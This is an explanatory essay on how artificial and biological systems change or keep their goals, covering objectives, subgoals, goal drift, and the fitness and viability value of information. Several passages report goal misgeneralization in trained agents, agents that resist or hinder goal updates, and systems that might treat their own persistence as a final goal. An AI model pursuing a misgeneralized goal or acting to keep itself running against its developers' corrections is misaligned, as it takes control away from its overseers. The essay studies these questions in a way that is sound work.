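# Can artificial systems revise their own goals when their environment changes?

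## What it means for a system to change its goals

An adaptive system changes what it does when its surroundings change. Examples include thermostats, traffic lights that respond to queues, and software agents that write code or book travel on a person's instructions. Engineers usually define adaptation relative to an existing goal. Gershenson (2019), in *Guiding the Self-organization of Cyber-Physical Systems*, calls a change adaptive if it responds to the state of the environment and helps the system fulfil its goals. His example is a junction where the number of waiting cars differs every time the light turns green. The lights work best when their timings change just as often, but the goal engineers gave them, to move traffic through, stays the same.

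People change their goals, sometimes knowingly. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a philosophical paper on the motives of advanced machines, gives the example of someone who decides to have a child and expects to value the child for its own sake later, but doesn't yet. Whether an artificial system can do anything comparable depends partly on what counts as its goal, and engineers and philosophers use the word "goal" to mean several different things.

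### Objectives, policies and subgoals

An objective function is a rule that scores outcomes, and engineers build or train a system to score highly on it. A learning agent's objective function is called a reward function, and it scores each step the agent takes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard formal definition. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to the move from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. The agent's return over a run is the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, where the discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Theorists who study an idealised rational agent call its objective function a utility function, which ranks whole outcomes or histories.

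A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action from what it observes, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. The policy need not contain the reward function used to train it, so a robot can run on its policy alone after training.

Some definitions of a goal also include the discount rate. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a study of agents that accept changes to their goals, defines a goal as the pair $(R,\gamma)$ of reward function and discount rate. Under that definition, an agent that starts to discount future rewards more steeply has a new goal, even if the rewards stay the same.

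A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal is one it pursues to achieve another goal. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes the usual hierarchy, with broad goals at the top, more specific subgoals below them and executable actions at the bottom. Designers don't have to write the subgoals down. According to *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), once designers have given a system a goal, the environment and the time available make certain means necessary for achieving it, including means the designers never considered.

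### Four levels of change

An imaginary robot carries parcels across a warehouse. Its objective function scores each trip as the minutes it takes plus a 2-minute penalty for every near-miss with a person, and the robot picks the route with the lowest expected score. One morning a collapsed rack closes the main aisle, leaving two routes. The short one runs through the packing area and takes 3 minutes, with a near-miss on every second trip. The long one follows the outside wall and takes 5 minutes, with no people along the way.

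The short route has a penalty of 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4 and the long one has a penalty of 5, so the robot drives through the packing area. It behaves differently, using new means, but scores outcomes as before. If its policy already covered closed aisles, the policy is also unchanged, and only its input is new.

A system can adopt a new subgoal while keeping its final goal. Suppose a delivery robot has to take a detour that needs more charge than its battery holds, so it visits the charging dock first. Recharging is a new goal, but the robot pursues it only to make the delivery. Bostrom regards changes of this kind as routine for any intelligent agent that gains new information. Usage varies, though. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example of a cyclist who gets a flat tyre on the way to a friend and turns to fixing it. It calls this changing goals, although the cyclist has only added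 a subgoal and is still trying to reach the friend.

**Revised objective.** Near-misses in the packing area keep stopping work, and after a week the robot's software raises the penalty from 2 minutes to 6. The short route now counts as 3 + 6 × 0.5 = 6 minutes, so the robot goes round by the wall. The new penalty has reversed how the software ranks some outcomes. This is goal revision, a change in what a system pursues rather than how it pursues it. *Human Simulation Computation* (2026), a design proposal without a working system, includes a step like this, in which the system updates its hierarchy of goals to put more emphasis on safety. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) instead treats safety in a self-driving car as an invariant that must hold at every moment, alongside transient goals such as the current destination. A robot designed that way could not make this revision, because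 it would have no safety weight to change.

**Revised governing criterion.** A system's governing criterion is whatever determines which changes of goal it keeps. Suppose the robot's software selected a penalty of 6 over 2 using a rule that tries out penalties and keeps whichever gets the most parcels delivered on time. That rule is the robot's governing criterion. A deeper change would replace the rule itself, for example with one that keeps whichever penalty leads to the fewest injuries.

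Machines described as "questioning their goals" often can't revise the standard by which they judge those goals. Argyris (1991), in *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*, an essay on management, contrasts a thermostat that switches on the heat below 68 degrees with one that could ask why its setting is 68 and look for a temperature that heats the room more economically. He calls the first kind of learning single-loop and the second double-loop. The second thermostat can revise its setting, but not the purpose of heating the room economically. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) describes planning software with the same limit. These planners can change goals partway through a plan, so a delivery agent in difficulty might deliver only one of its two packages. They choose the new goal using a built-in formula based on its distance from the old goal, its consistency with the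 actions already taken, and the cost of the plan it requires.

Raising the robot's penalty from 2 to 6 can be correctly described as a change of objective or as a change of means. It is a change of means if the robot's objective is on-time delivery and the penalty is just a setting that serves it. It helps to adopt a convention in which the objective function is the rule the system uses to choose between actions, and the governing criterion is whatever acts on that rule. The penalty affects the choice of route, so under this convention it is part of the objective function.

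### Why observers confuse the levels

If the penalty had stayed at 2 but the packing area had grown busier, with an average of 1.5 near-misses per trip, the short route's total would again be 3 + 2 × 1.5 = 6, and the robot would again go round by the wall. An observer would see the same switch in both cases, but the robot's objective changes only when the penalty does.

Behaviour can also vary a great deal while the goal behind it stays the same. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Herbert Simon describes an ant crossing a beach. It angles up a small dune, detours around a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but the ant is heading home throughout. Simon attributed the complexity of the path to the surface of the beach.

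Working backwards from behaviour to a reward function is a research field of its own, inverse reinforcement learning, and the field has had to live with this ambiguity from early on. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Ng and Russell, names as a key issue the large set of reward functions for which one observed policy is optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three causes:

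- A reward function that gives the same reward for everything makes any behaviour optimal.
- Rescaling all the rewards changes nothing in what the agent does.
- Two quite different reward functions may happen to recommend the same actions in the environment at hand.

Even unlimited observations of the same kind leave some ambiguity about a system's reward function, which Skalse and colleagues characterise. One transformation they build on is potential shaping, which gives every state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ (zero for states that end the run) and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step. Over a whole run these additions cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state, so the optimal policies stay the same in every environment. An engineer could therefore change nearly every number in a robot's reward function without changing its best course of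 action. So a changed reward function, like changed behaviour, is poor evidence of a changed goal.

The best-known experiments on the problem come from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a video game, CoinRun, in which it earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. Nothing in the agent had changed, so it had not switched goals, although its behaviour could give that impression. It had not seen the test levels in training, and on the levels it had seen, "get the coin" and "go right" produced identical behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax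 Regret* (2025) formally defines this kind of shift as one in which levels where the true goal and its stand-in require different behaviour are rare in training and common in deployment.

Subgoals and final goals can be just as hard to separate. In another game that Langosco and colleagues used, the agent earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to gather all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worth nothing. Collecting keys, which the designers saw as a subgoal, had come to operate much like a final goal.

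Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, concluding that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They use the example of a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese in a maze. It may want that cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and in a maze without cheese, a mouse seeking cheese looks just like one wandering at random. They see a similar problem with inferring goals from a network's internal states, since a probe must also distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific version of it. The argument is weaker for systems that consult an explicit objective, because an engineer can read that objective in the code. It applies fully to trained networks, which make up most of the systems in dispute.

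Varying the environment narrows the range of goals that could explain an agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues ran further tests on whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right, and the results favoured "move right". Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove for one class of decision problems that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity, provided that the agent has the same reward in all of them. But that condition assumes the agent's goal stays the same, which is what a study of goal revision needs to test. A better check is to restore the old environment. If the packing area returns to one near-miss every second trip, a robot with a penalty of 2 goes back to the short route as soon as it detects the change, while a robot with a penalty of 6 stays by the wall.

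### Revision, drift, damage and error

An agent's goal can be changed by someone other than the agent. In *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a web browser, the testers give an agent one instruction and send it a revision partway through. They time each revision by a milestone, a stage that every successful attempt at the current goal must reach, so that agents taking different paths receive the revision at comparable points. The benchmark tests how well an agent follows someone else's revision. *Corrigibility Transformation* also assumes that a developer sets the goal and may later want to correct it. It treats the physical storage of the goal as part of the state of the world, so two states can be identical except for the agent's goal. An update is then an event in the world that the agent's own actions can help or hinder.

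One party can also propose a revision that another must approve. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), another design proposal, allows an agent to adopt a subgoal on its own if the subgoal stays within the existing mission, adds no permissions, has a measurable test of success, has a time or budget limit, and can be reversed. Changes to the founding mission go to the owner for approval.

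A goal can also change without anyone proposing it. Suppose the robot's software rounds the penalty down slightly each time it saves the figure, so that 6 becomes 5.9 and eventually 4. This is goal drift, a gradual departure from an assigned goal that no rule or decision of the system called for. It would still be drift even if the final penalty happened to be sensible. Experimenters have tried to measure drift in agents built on language models. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the original task could lose influence in such agents as observations and error messages pile up in the text that the model works from. The paper argues for two separate mechanisms, a fast one that keeps restoring the current goal and a slow one that revises the goal after persistent failure, if necessary by asking a human overseer. It warns that combining the two makes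 the agent either rigid or uncontrolled.

Damage is more abrupt, as when a memory fault sets the penalty to zero. An error leaves the objective unchanged. A robot with a dirty camera lens may count no people in the packing area and drive through at speed, even though its penalty is still 6. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a related distinction between a policy that acts incompetently in unfamiliar conditions and one that competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues test for this distinction by asking whether the recorded behaviour is better predicted by treating the policy as an agent that pursues some reward function or as a device that executes a fixed rule. If the agent account predicts better and the intended reward is low, the policy is pursuing the wrong goal. They carried out the full calculation only in a small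 grid world.

### One lifetime or many

A population's goals can also change without any individual altering its own. If a firm runs a hundred robots with different built-in penalties, scraps the worst performers each year and builds copies of the rest, the typical penalty may climb from 2 to 6 in ten years, even though each robot's penalty stays fixed. This change comes from differences in fitness, the rate at which a type leaves copies of itself in a given environment. Selection and individual goal change can also occur together, as in Bailey's reward-updating experiment with simulated populations.

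Selection for fitness does not necessarily produce agents whose goal is fitness. Langosco and colleagues point out that evolution optimised for genetic fitness and produced humans who tend to care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants. Selection can also spread copying errors. Bostrom mentions that a mind copied from a human template could end up with corrupted goals. In a single agent that is damage, but in a population, a miscopied penalty that happens to suit the warehouse will spread.

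### Four questions for any system

Claims that a system "changes its own goals" are easier to compare when we know what changed, what prompted the change, what standard determined whether the change lasted, and who set that standard. For the warehouse robot, the answers could be as follows.

| The robot... | What changed | What prompted it | What decided whether it lasted | Who set the standard |
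|---|---|---|---|---|
| takes another route | the means | a closed aisle | the cost of the trip | the designers |
| recharges first | a subgoal | a detour too long for the battery | the cost of the trip | the designers |
| raises the near-miss penalty | the objective function | repeated stoppages in the packing area | parcels delivered on time | the designers |
| judges penalties by injuries instead of punctuality | the governing criterion | an injury | whether the firm keeps the robot in service | the firm and its customers, perhaps without ever stating it |

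## Adaptation as the persistence of information

If a firm scraps some of its robots every year and copies others, the fleet's typical penalty for near misses can rise even though no robot changes its own penalty. The firm still has a purpose when it chooses which robots to scrap. Plants and bacteria adapt in much the same way without anyone choosing which ones survive. Biologists can predict how they will adapt without naming a goal, because they need to know only which types leave more copies in which conditions.

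Desert annuals, for example, have only one chance to reproduce once they germinate, and in many years too little rain falls. Many of these plants spread their seeds' germination over several years, so that a drought kills only some of their offspring. Biologists call this bet-hedging. *The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) presents a model of bet-hedging that links a population's growth to the information its members have about their surroundings.

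### Copies and the information they carry

In a simplified version, each year is equally likely to be wet or dry, and all seeds face the same conditions. Each seed develops into a wet form or a dry form, and leaves 4 offspring if its form matches the year and none if it doesn't. A lineage (a plant and all its descendants) inherits a fixed split, the proportion of its seeds that take each form.

A lineage whose seeds all take the wet form quadruples in every wet year and dies out in the first dry one. With an even split, half the seeds die each year and the other half leave 4 offspring each, so the lineage doubles whatever the weather. A 70/30 split multiplies the lineage by 2.8 in a wet year and by 1.2 in a dry one. Over one wet year and one dry year, that lineage grows 3.36-fold, compared with 4-fold for the even split. After enough years, nearly all the seeds in the desert belong to lineages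 that split about evenly.

The surviving seeds then carry information about the climate. A botanist with no weather records could estimate from their split that wet and dry years are equally common. This information persisted because the seeds carrying it left more copies, although no seed had a goal and nobody set a standard for it to meet. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* names the geneticist Motoo Kimura, writing in 1961, as one of the first to treat natural selection as a process that gains information about the environment.

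Growth multiplies from year to year, so it is easiest to measure by its logarithm. With base-2 logarithms, 1 bit of growth is one doubling, and a lineage's long-run growth rate is

$$g(x)=\sum_e p(e)\,\log_2\big[d_e\,x(e)\big]$$

Here $p(e)$ is the probability of a year of type $e$, $x(e)$ is the proportion of seeds in the matching form, and $d_e$ is the number of offspring a matching seed leaves. With an even split, the population grows by $\log_2(4\times 0.5)=1$ bit a year.

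### What a cue is worth

Suppose the seeds can sense something in the soil that perfectly predicts the coming year. Every seed can then take the right form, so the lineage quadruples every year, a growth rate of 2 bits a year, which is 1 bit more than without the cue.

A less reliable cue adds less to the growth rate. If the same cue reaches all the seeds and is right in nine years out of ten, a lineage that always follows it dies out the first year the cue is wrong. The best response is for 90% of the seeds to follow the cue and 10% to take the other form. The lineage then multiplies by 3.6 when the cue is right and by 0.4 when it is wrong, which gives $0.9\log_2 3.6+0.1\log_2 0.4\approx 1.53$ bits a year, about 0.53 bits more than with no cue.

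Information theory gives the same two figures without relying on the seed example. The entropy $H(E)=-\sum_e p(e)\log_2 p(e)$ measures uncertainty about the environment, which is 1 bit when two kinds of year are equally likely. A 90% accurate cue reduces this uncertainty to $H(E|C)$, about 0.47 bits. The difference of 0.53 bits is the mutual information between cue and environment, $I(E;C)=H(E)-H(E|C)$, and it equals the extra growth that the cue makes possible.

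Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues call this gain the fitness value of information. They define it as the greatest loss of fitness at which natural selection would still favour the ability to detect the cue and respond to it. A gain of 0.53 bits multiplies growth by about 1.44, so a lineage with the sensor would outgrow one without it even if growing the sensor reduced its offspring by 30%.

They explain the match between growth and information with an extreme case. Ten environments are equally likely, and an organism survives only in the one that fits its form. Without a cue, a lineage does best by spreading its members evenly over all ten forms, and a tenth of them survive. If a cue narrows the possibilities to five, a fifth can survive. The cue provides 1 bit of information by halving the possibilities, and the doubling of survivors is a 1-bit increase in growth.

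The mathematics is older than its use in biology. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025) credits John Kelly with first deriving bet-hedging from information theory, in 1956. Kelly was writing about gamblers, who face the same problem as the seeds, because anyone who bets everything on one outcome every time eventually loses it all.

The result is surprising because mutual information doesn't measure usefulness. As Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues point out, the time of sunrise on Mars contains as much information as the time of sunrise on Earth, but hardly any species on Earth has a use for the time of sunrise on Mars. This problem doesn't arise in the seed model because the modeler has already excluded irrelevant variables. The only environmental variable is the weather, which determines which seeds live.

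### The cost of outdated information

Now the climate changes, and 80% of years are wet. Lineages with an even split still double every year, so they still grow by 1 bit a year. But the best split is now 80/20, which multiplies a lineage by 3.2 in a wet year and by 0.8 in a dry one, for a growth rate of $0.8\log_2 3.2+0.2\log_2 0.8\approx 1.28$ bits a year. Lineages with the even split, which was best in the old climate, now grow 0.28 bits a year less than those with the 80/20 split.

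Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues separate this cost from the cost of not knowing the weather by rewriting the growth rate as

$$g(x)=\sum_e p(e)\log_2 d_e\;-\;H(E)\;-\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,x)$$

The first term is the growth of a lineage that always matched the year, here 2 bits. The second is the growth lost to uncertainty, which fell from 1 bit to 0.72 when the climate became more predictable. The third is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_e p(e)\log_2[p(e)/x(e)]$, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when the inherited split equals the true frequencies and 0.28 bits when the split is even but the climate is 80/20. Only this term depends on the lineage's split, so it measures the growth lost to outdated information.

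A lineage with the even split loses 0.28 bits of growth a year, so over twenty years, sixteen of them wet, a lineage with the 80/20 split grows about 47 times as much. No seed changes its split during that time. The population adapts because some lineages already had a better split or acquired one through a copying error. It couldn't adapt if every seed had inherited exactly the same split.

When 80% of years are wet, the average number of offspring in a single year is highest if every seed takes the wet form. Each seed then leaves 3.2 offspring on average, more than under any mixed strategy. But a lineage of such seeds has only about an 11% chance of getting through ten years without a dry one. Selection over many generations therefore favours a mixed strategy, which a planner maximising the one-year average would reject.

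Hidalgo, Grilli and colleagues (2014), in *Information-based fitness and the emergence of criticality in living systems*, use the same divergence to simulate agents that face many environments at once. Each agent's internal state is a probability distribution over strings of on-off variables, somewhat like a pattern of active and inactive genes. An agent is more likely to reproduce if its average divergence from the environments it meets is small. When the environments were similar, the agents evolved states suited to their particular details. When the environments varied widely, the agents evolved towards a critical point between an ordered state that barely responds to change and a disordered state overwhelmed by noise. Near that point, small adjustments to an agent's parameters can match very different environments.

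Hidalgo and colleagues got similar results when individual agents adjusted their own parameters, keeping a change only if it raised their fitness. The simulations suggest that a variable world favours flexibility over a precise fit. But the team assumes that a closer match means higher fitness, whereas in the seed model that relationship follows from counting survivors.

### Where growth and information come apart

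The value of a cue equals its mutual information only under certain conditions, one of which is that organisms can hedge freely. In another example from Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues, seeds can take one of two forms. One form leaves 5 offspring in a wet year and 1 in a dry year, and the other leaves 3 in a dry year and 1 in a wet year. If the two kinds of year are equally likely, a perfect cue still carries 1 bit, but it adds only about 0.65 bits of growth, because a seed that guesses wrong still leaves 1 offspring. If 90% of years are wet, the best strategy without a cue is for every seed to take the wet form. A perfect cue then carries 0.47 bits and adds 0.16 bits of growth. They prove that in this kind of model a cue is never worth more than its mutual information.

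Populations can exceed that bound if their members sense the environment separately. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (Rivoire and Leibler, 2010) shows that randomness at the level of individuals, which has no counterpart in finance, can violate the bound. *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2019) finds that a signal each organism senses for itself is always worth more on average than its mutual information, because selection favours the organisms that happened to sense correctly. If each seed has its own 90% accurate sensor and the errors are independent, 90% of a large population matches the environment every year. The lineage then multiplies by 3.6 each year, a growth of 1.85 bits, compared with 1.53 when all the seeds share one cue.

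More information also brings diminishing returns. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) calculates that, for simple self-copying individuals, each further bit increases fitness, but by less than the last. As the gains shrink, the resources used to collect information matter more. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* accepts the standard result that information can never lower an organism's reproductive value if collecting it uses no resources, but argues that collecting it is not always the best policy when resources are needed. For example, a sensor that improves a seed's forecasts from 98% to 99% accuracy may use resources that could have produced more offspring than the better forecasts save.

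### Information that keeps a system in existence

The seed model applies only to a population that copies itself. But a single bird also responds to its surroundings, and so might a machine that never reproduces. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) offers a theory that applies to any physical system, regardless of its evolutionary history. It defines semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to continue to exist.

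An analyst who applies the theory begins by dividing the world into a system $X$ and an environment $Y$, and picks a length of time $\tau$. The analyst also needs a viability function, which scores how far the system still exists at time $\tau$. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the system's entropy:

$$V=\sum_{x_\tau} p(x_\tau)\log_2 p(x_\tau)$$

This score is lowest when the system is equally likely to be in any of its possible states, and it rises as the probability concentrates on a few of them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose it partly because the states in which an organism works are extremely rare. By one estimate they cite, only about one in $2^{46,000,000}$ arrangements of a bacterium's atoms makes a living *E. coli*. A system with high entropy, and so a low score, is therefore very unlikely to be in a working state. They acknowledge that low entropy doesn't guarantee a working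 state either.

Next, the analyst scrambles the link between system and environment. The actual starting probabilities $p(x_0,y_0)$ include correlations, such as the one between a bird's memory and the places where its food is hidden. Scrambling replaces them with $p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$, which keeps the same birds and the same forests but pairs them at random. The laws that govern what happens afterwards stay as they were. The analyst follows both versions to time $\tau$ and compares them:

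$$\Delta V=V_{\text{actual}}-V_{\text{scrambled}}$$

Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this difference the viability value of information, and they illustrate it with three cases:

- Swapping rocks between fields makes almost no difference to how many crumble within a year, so a rock's information about its field has very little value.
- A hurricane is more dynamic and depends on energy flowing from warm sea to cold air. But a hurricane moved to another patch of warm sea under cold air would be much the same an hour later, so again the value is low.
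- A bird that has hidden food for the year can't find it in a random forest and is more likely to die, so its information is worth a great deal.

The value of information can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better if its information about the food were scrambled.

Full scrambling shows that some of the information matters but not which part. Suppose an animal has 1 bit about which of two places holds food and 1,000 more bits about its surroundings that don't affect its survival. To find the useful bit, the analyst scrambles only part of the information by merging some states of the environment so that the animal can't distinguish them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's information/viability curve plots the highest viability that any such merging allows for each amount of information left intact. The amount of semantic information is the smallest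 amount that keeps viability at its actual level, which in this example is 1 bit out of 1,001.

In one simulation, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five locations with exact information about which one holds food, which amounts to $\log_2 5\approx 2.32$ bits. It can eat from any location within one step. If the food is in location 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat at once, so it doesn't need to distinguish between those three. Only the distinction between "left end", "right end" and "near the middle" affects its survival, and that comes to about 1.37 bits. So roughly 60% of the agent's information is semantic.

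Acquiring information can take far less energy than the information helps a system gain. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example, a hamburger with a million joules of usable energy is in one of two places, and the system has time to visit only one. Without the bit that specifies the hamburger's location, the system loses half a million joules on average. Acquiring a bit at room temperature takes at least about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules.

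The calculations above concern information that the system has at the start. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define a parallel measure for information that the system acquires over time, as when a bacterium repeatedly senses a chemical gradient and swims up it. To calculate this measure, the analyst scrambles the continuing flow of information from environment to system and leaves the starting state alone. This version is closer to adaptation in the ordinary sense, because the system responds to changes as they happen.

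Bartlett and colleagues regard the fitness value of information as a special kind of semantic information that concerns growth instead of survival. The two approaches still describe different things, because inherited information builds up in populations over generations, while an individual can hold semantic information that it will never pass on.

### Simulated foragers

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) reports the first test of the theory on a standard model from ecology. In the model, a forager moves across a flat area at constant speed and burns fuel at a constant rate. It can detect food within a distance $R$ and collect it within a shorter distance $r$. It turns towards food it detects, and dies when its fuel runs out. Its viability is its expected lifetime.

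Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the forager's information by adding noise to its sensor. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. A noise level of $\eta$ means that the forager's heading can be wrong by up to $180\eta$ degrees either way, and each detection supplies $\log_2(1/\eta)$ bits about direction. At low noise the expected lifetime barely changed. It fell steeply beyond a critical noise level, which they call the semantic threshold. The extra lifetime per bit of information peaked close to this threshold.

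The threshold follows from geometry. A forager that sets off at a slight angle still collects its target if it passes within $r$ of it. For a target at the edge of its detection range $R$, the sine of the angular error can be at most $r/R$. A forager that can detect food twice as far away as it can reach can therefore be off by up to 30 degrees in either direction. It needs $\log_2 6\approx 2.6$ bits per detection, and more precision barely helps. The threshold stayed the same when the researchers changed the forager's speed, used the median lifetime instead of the mean, and tried three other ways of searching for food.

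How much the information helps a forager survive depends on the environment. A faster forager covers more ground on the same fuel, and above a certain speed it finds enough food by chance to live almost indefinitely. At half that speed, a forager whose sensor provides no information still lives twice as long as its starting fuel would last. In an environment with enough food, a forager could gain nothing from even a perfect sensor.

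Bartlett and colleagues report similar thresholds in two very different models: Daisy-World, in which simulated life helps regulate the conditions of its planet, and a network of linked oscillators. In all of these models, the researchers wrote the rules for how the system responds, and those rules stayed fixed. The forager, for example, always turns towards the food it detects. So the experiments measure how much an existing adaptation is worth, but they don't show a system acquiring a new one.

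### Is "what persists, persists" empty?

One objection is that this account is circular. If fitness is the rate at which a type leaves copies, then "fitter types leave more copies" is true by definition. No observation could count against it, and a biologist could call any survivor well adapted.

The objection is right about that sentence, but the seed model makes predictions that could be false. A botanist can measure how often years are wet, how many offspring each form leaves in each kind of year and how reliable the available cues are. The model uses those figures to predict what proportion of seeds should take each form, before anyone counts which lineages survived. The proportion in real plants could have been quite different, but according to Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues, the best field studies of life histories in varying environments find that the amount of variation agrees quantitatively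 with the predicted optimum.

They also describe a gap in that evidence, which is that field biologists often can't tell whether plants vary at random, as bet-hedging requires, or in response to unidentified cues. If researchers can always suppose a hidden cue when the numbers don't fit, the prediction is much harder to refute. The ceiling on a cue's value helps by limiting what a hidden cue can explain. If a population gained 0.85 bits of growth from a signal carrying 0.53 bits, a single cue shared by all its members couldn't explain the gain, and biologists would have to look for individual sensing or some other departure from the model.

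Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory avoids circularity in another way, by comparing how long a system lasts with how long it would have lasted if its information had been scrambled. Rocks and food-caching birds both persist, but scrambling harms only the birds. Whether a given system would last as long without its information is a factual question that the definition of persistence doesn't settle. Answering it requires a simulation or a controlled experiment, because watching a system survive doesn't show how long it would have lasted without the information.

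### Who chooses the boundary, the timescale and the viability function?

The answer to that factual question depends equally on the timescale and the system boundary the analyst chooses. Over an hour, a food-caching bird in the wrong forest is about as likely to survive as one in the right forest, so its information has almost no value. Over a century, every bird dies wherever it is, so the information again has no value. If the analyst counts the bird and its hidden food as one system, the link between memory and food lies inside that system and no longer counts as information about the environment.

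Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that these choices are usually subjective. They advise picking a timescale on which information could affect survival, which for a human is between a tenth of a second and a hundred years. They also suggest a more objective method, searching for the boundaries, timescales and starting conditions that maximise semantic information. A program could then detect agents in a physical system automatically. But they leave open which of their several measures to maximise, and someone must supply a viability function before the search can begin. They also assume that the boundary stays fixed, which is a poor fit for anything that grows.

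The viability function is the hardest of these choices to defend, because the theory was meant to avoid goals assigned by an outside observer. Kolchinsky's publications differ on who or what defines it. The 2018 paper states that the scientist determines the viability function from outside. Sowinski and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, describe viability as "endogenously defined", and Bartlett and colleagues, also including him, call it an emergent property of the dynamics. The forager fits the 2018 description better. Its dynamics determine how long it runs, but the researchers decided that an empty fuel tank counts as death and that lifetime is what matters. If a forager had refuelled after a day at a standstill, they would have had to choose between two definitions of survival.

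Kolchinsky and Wolpert anticipate the objection that a viability function is just a renamed utility function. They reply that a viability function must make sense for every physical system, including rocks and galaxies, whereas utility functions are specific to a situation. They add that an agent must continue to exist to achieve almost any long-term objective, so viability captures something that nearly all utility functions share. They also think viability might be derivable from the system's own dynamics.

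Later researchers have used that freedom in ways that weaken the first reply. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) lists several possible viability functions, including distance from equilibrium and the work that a change requires. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) applies the theory to an engineered system and widens the definition to information that a system needs to "achieve its goal or maintain its existence". This wording lets an engineer replace viability with a designed objective. The mathematics works equally well, but the result is no longer evidence about any goal of the system's own.

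*Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology* (2025) makes progress on deriving viability from dynamics, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern in this grid that travels by repeatedly rebuilding itself. The paper defines it as a group of "on" cells with a surrounding layer of "off" cells, and works out from the rules which configurations allow it to continue and which destroy it. Researchers therefore don't have to decide what is good for a glider, though they still have to decide which pattern counts as one. The paper presents living cells as a distant goal, to be reached through simulated protocells and other intermediate steps.

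### Does a persisting system have persistence as its goal?

A rock can last for a million years without pursuing anything, so persistence alone is not evidence of a goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information, a standard that a bird meets but a rock doesn't. They describe self-maintenance as an intrinsic goal of such agents.

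But a system can use information that keeps it in existence without pursuing its own existence. The warehouse robot from the previous section has a map of the aisles. If someone scrambled the map, the robot would miss its deliveries and the firm would scrap it, so over months the map has a high viability value. Yet the robot's software scores routes by minutes and near-misses, not by whether the robot will be scrapped. The robot stays in service because it pursues a different goal that the firm happens to reward. Similarly, the seeds have a rule that links a cue to a form, and they don't compare outcomes at all.

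Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure can't distinguish these cases because they designed it to work without any assumptions about a system's internal representations. That is an advantage when the system is a bacterium or a hurricane, but it means the measure can show which information contributes to survival and not whether the system is trying to survive. Menezes makes the stronger claim that evolved goals reduce to persistence. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) holds that only self-producing organisms have an intrinsic drive to stay alive.

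A system's response to an unfamiliar threat would be better evidence of whether it has persistence as a final goal than a long record of survival. A system with that goal, and enough ability to act on it, should look for new means of persisting when its usual ones fail. Sowinski and colleagues' forager does not do this. With a badly damaged sensor, it heads the wrong way each time it detects an item, and keeps doing so until its fuel runs out.

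## How designed objectives differ from selection for persistence

The warehouse robot and the desert seeds both end up suited to their surroundings, but only the robot's standard of success is stored inside it, as a scoring formula in its software. A biologist can write down a formula for the seeds' growth, but the seeds don't contain it, and their survival depends on the rain whether or not anyone has written it.

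The two standards also respond differently to change. When the imaginary desert became wetter, the best split of seeds shifted without anyone changing it, whereas the robot's near-miss penalty stays the same until a person or a program edits it. A seed that takes the wrong form dies, while a robot that does badly on one trip can try another route on the next.

Many real systems combine designed objectives with selection for persistence. Engineers breed programs by selection, and AI companies train models on objectives they have chosen, then compete for customers with those models.

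### Selection under contract

A genetic algorithm evolves solutions to a problem. It represents each candidate as a string of numbers or symbols, such as a list of design parameters for an aircraft. It scores every string with a fitness function and gives the high scorers more offspring in the next generation, with random changes. Only the fitness function and the meaning of the strings depend on the problem.

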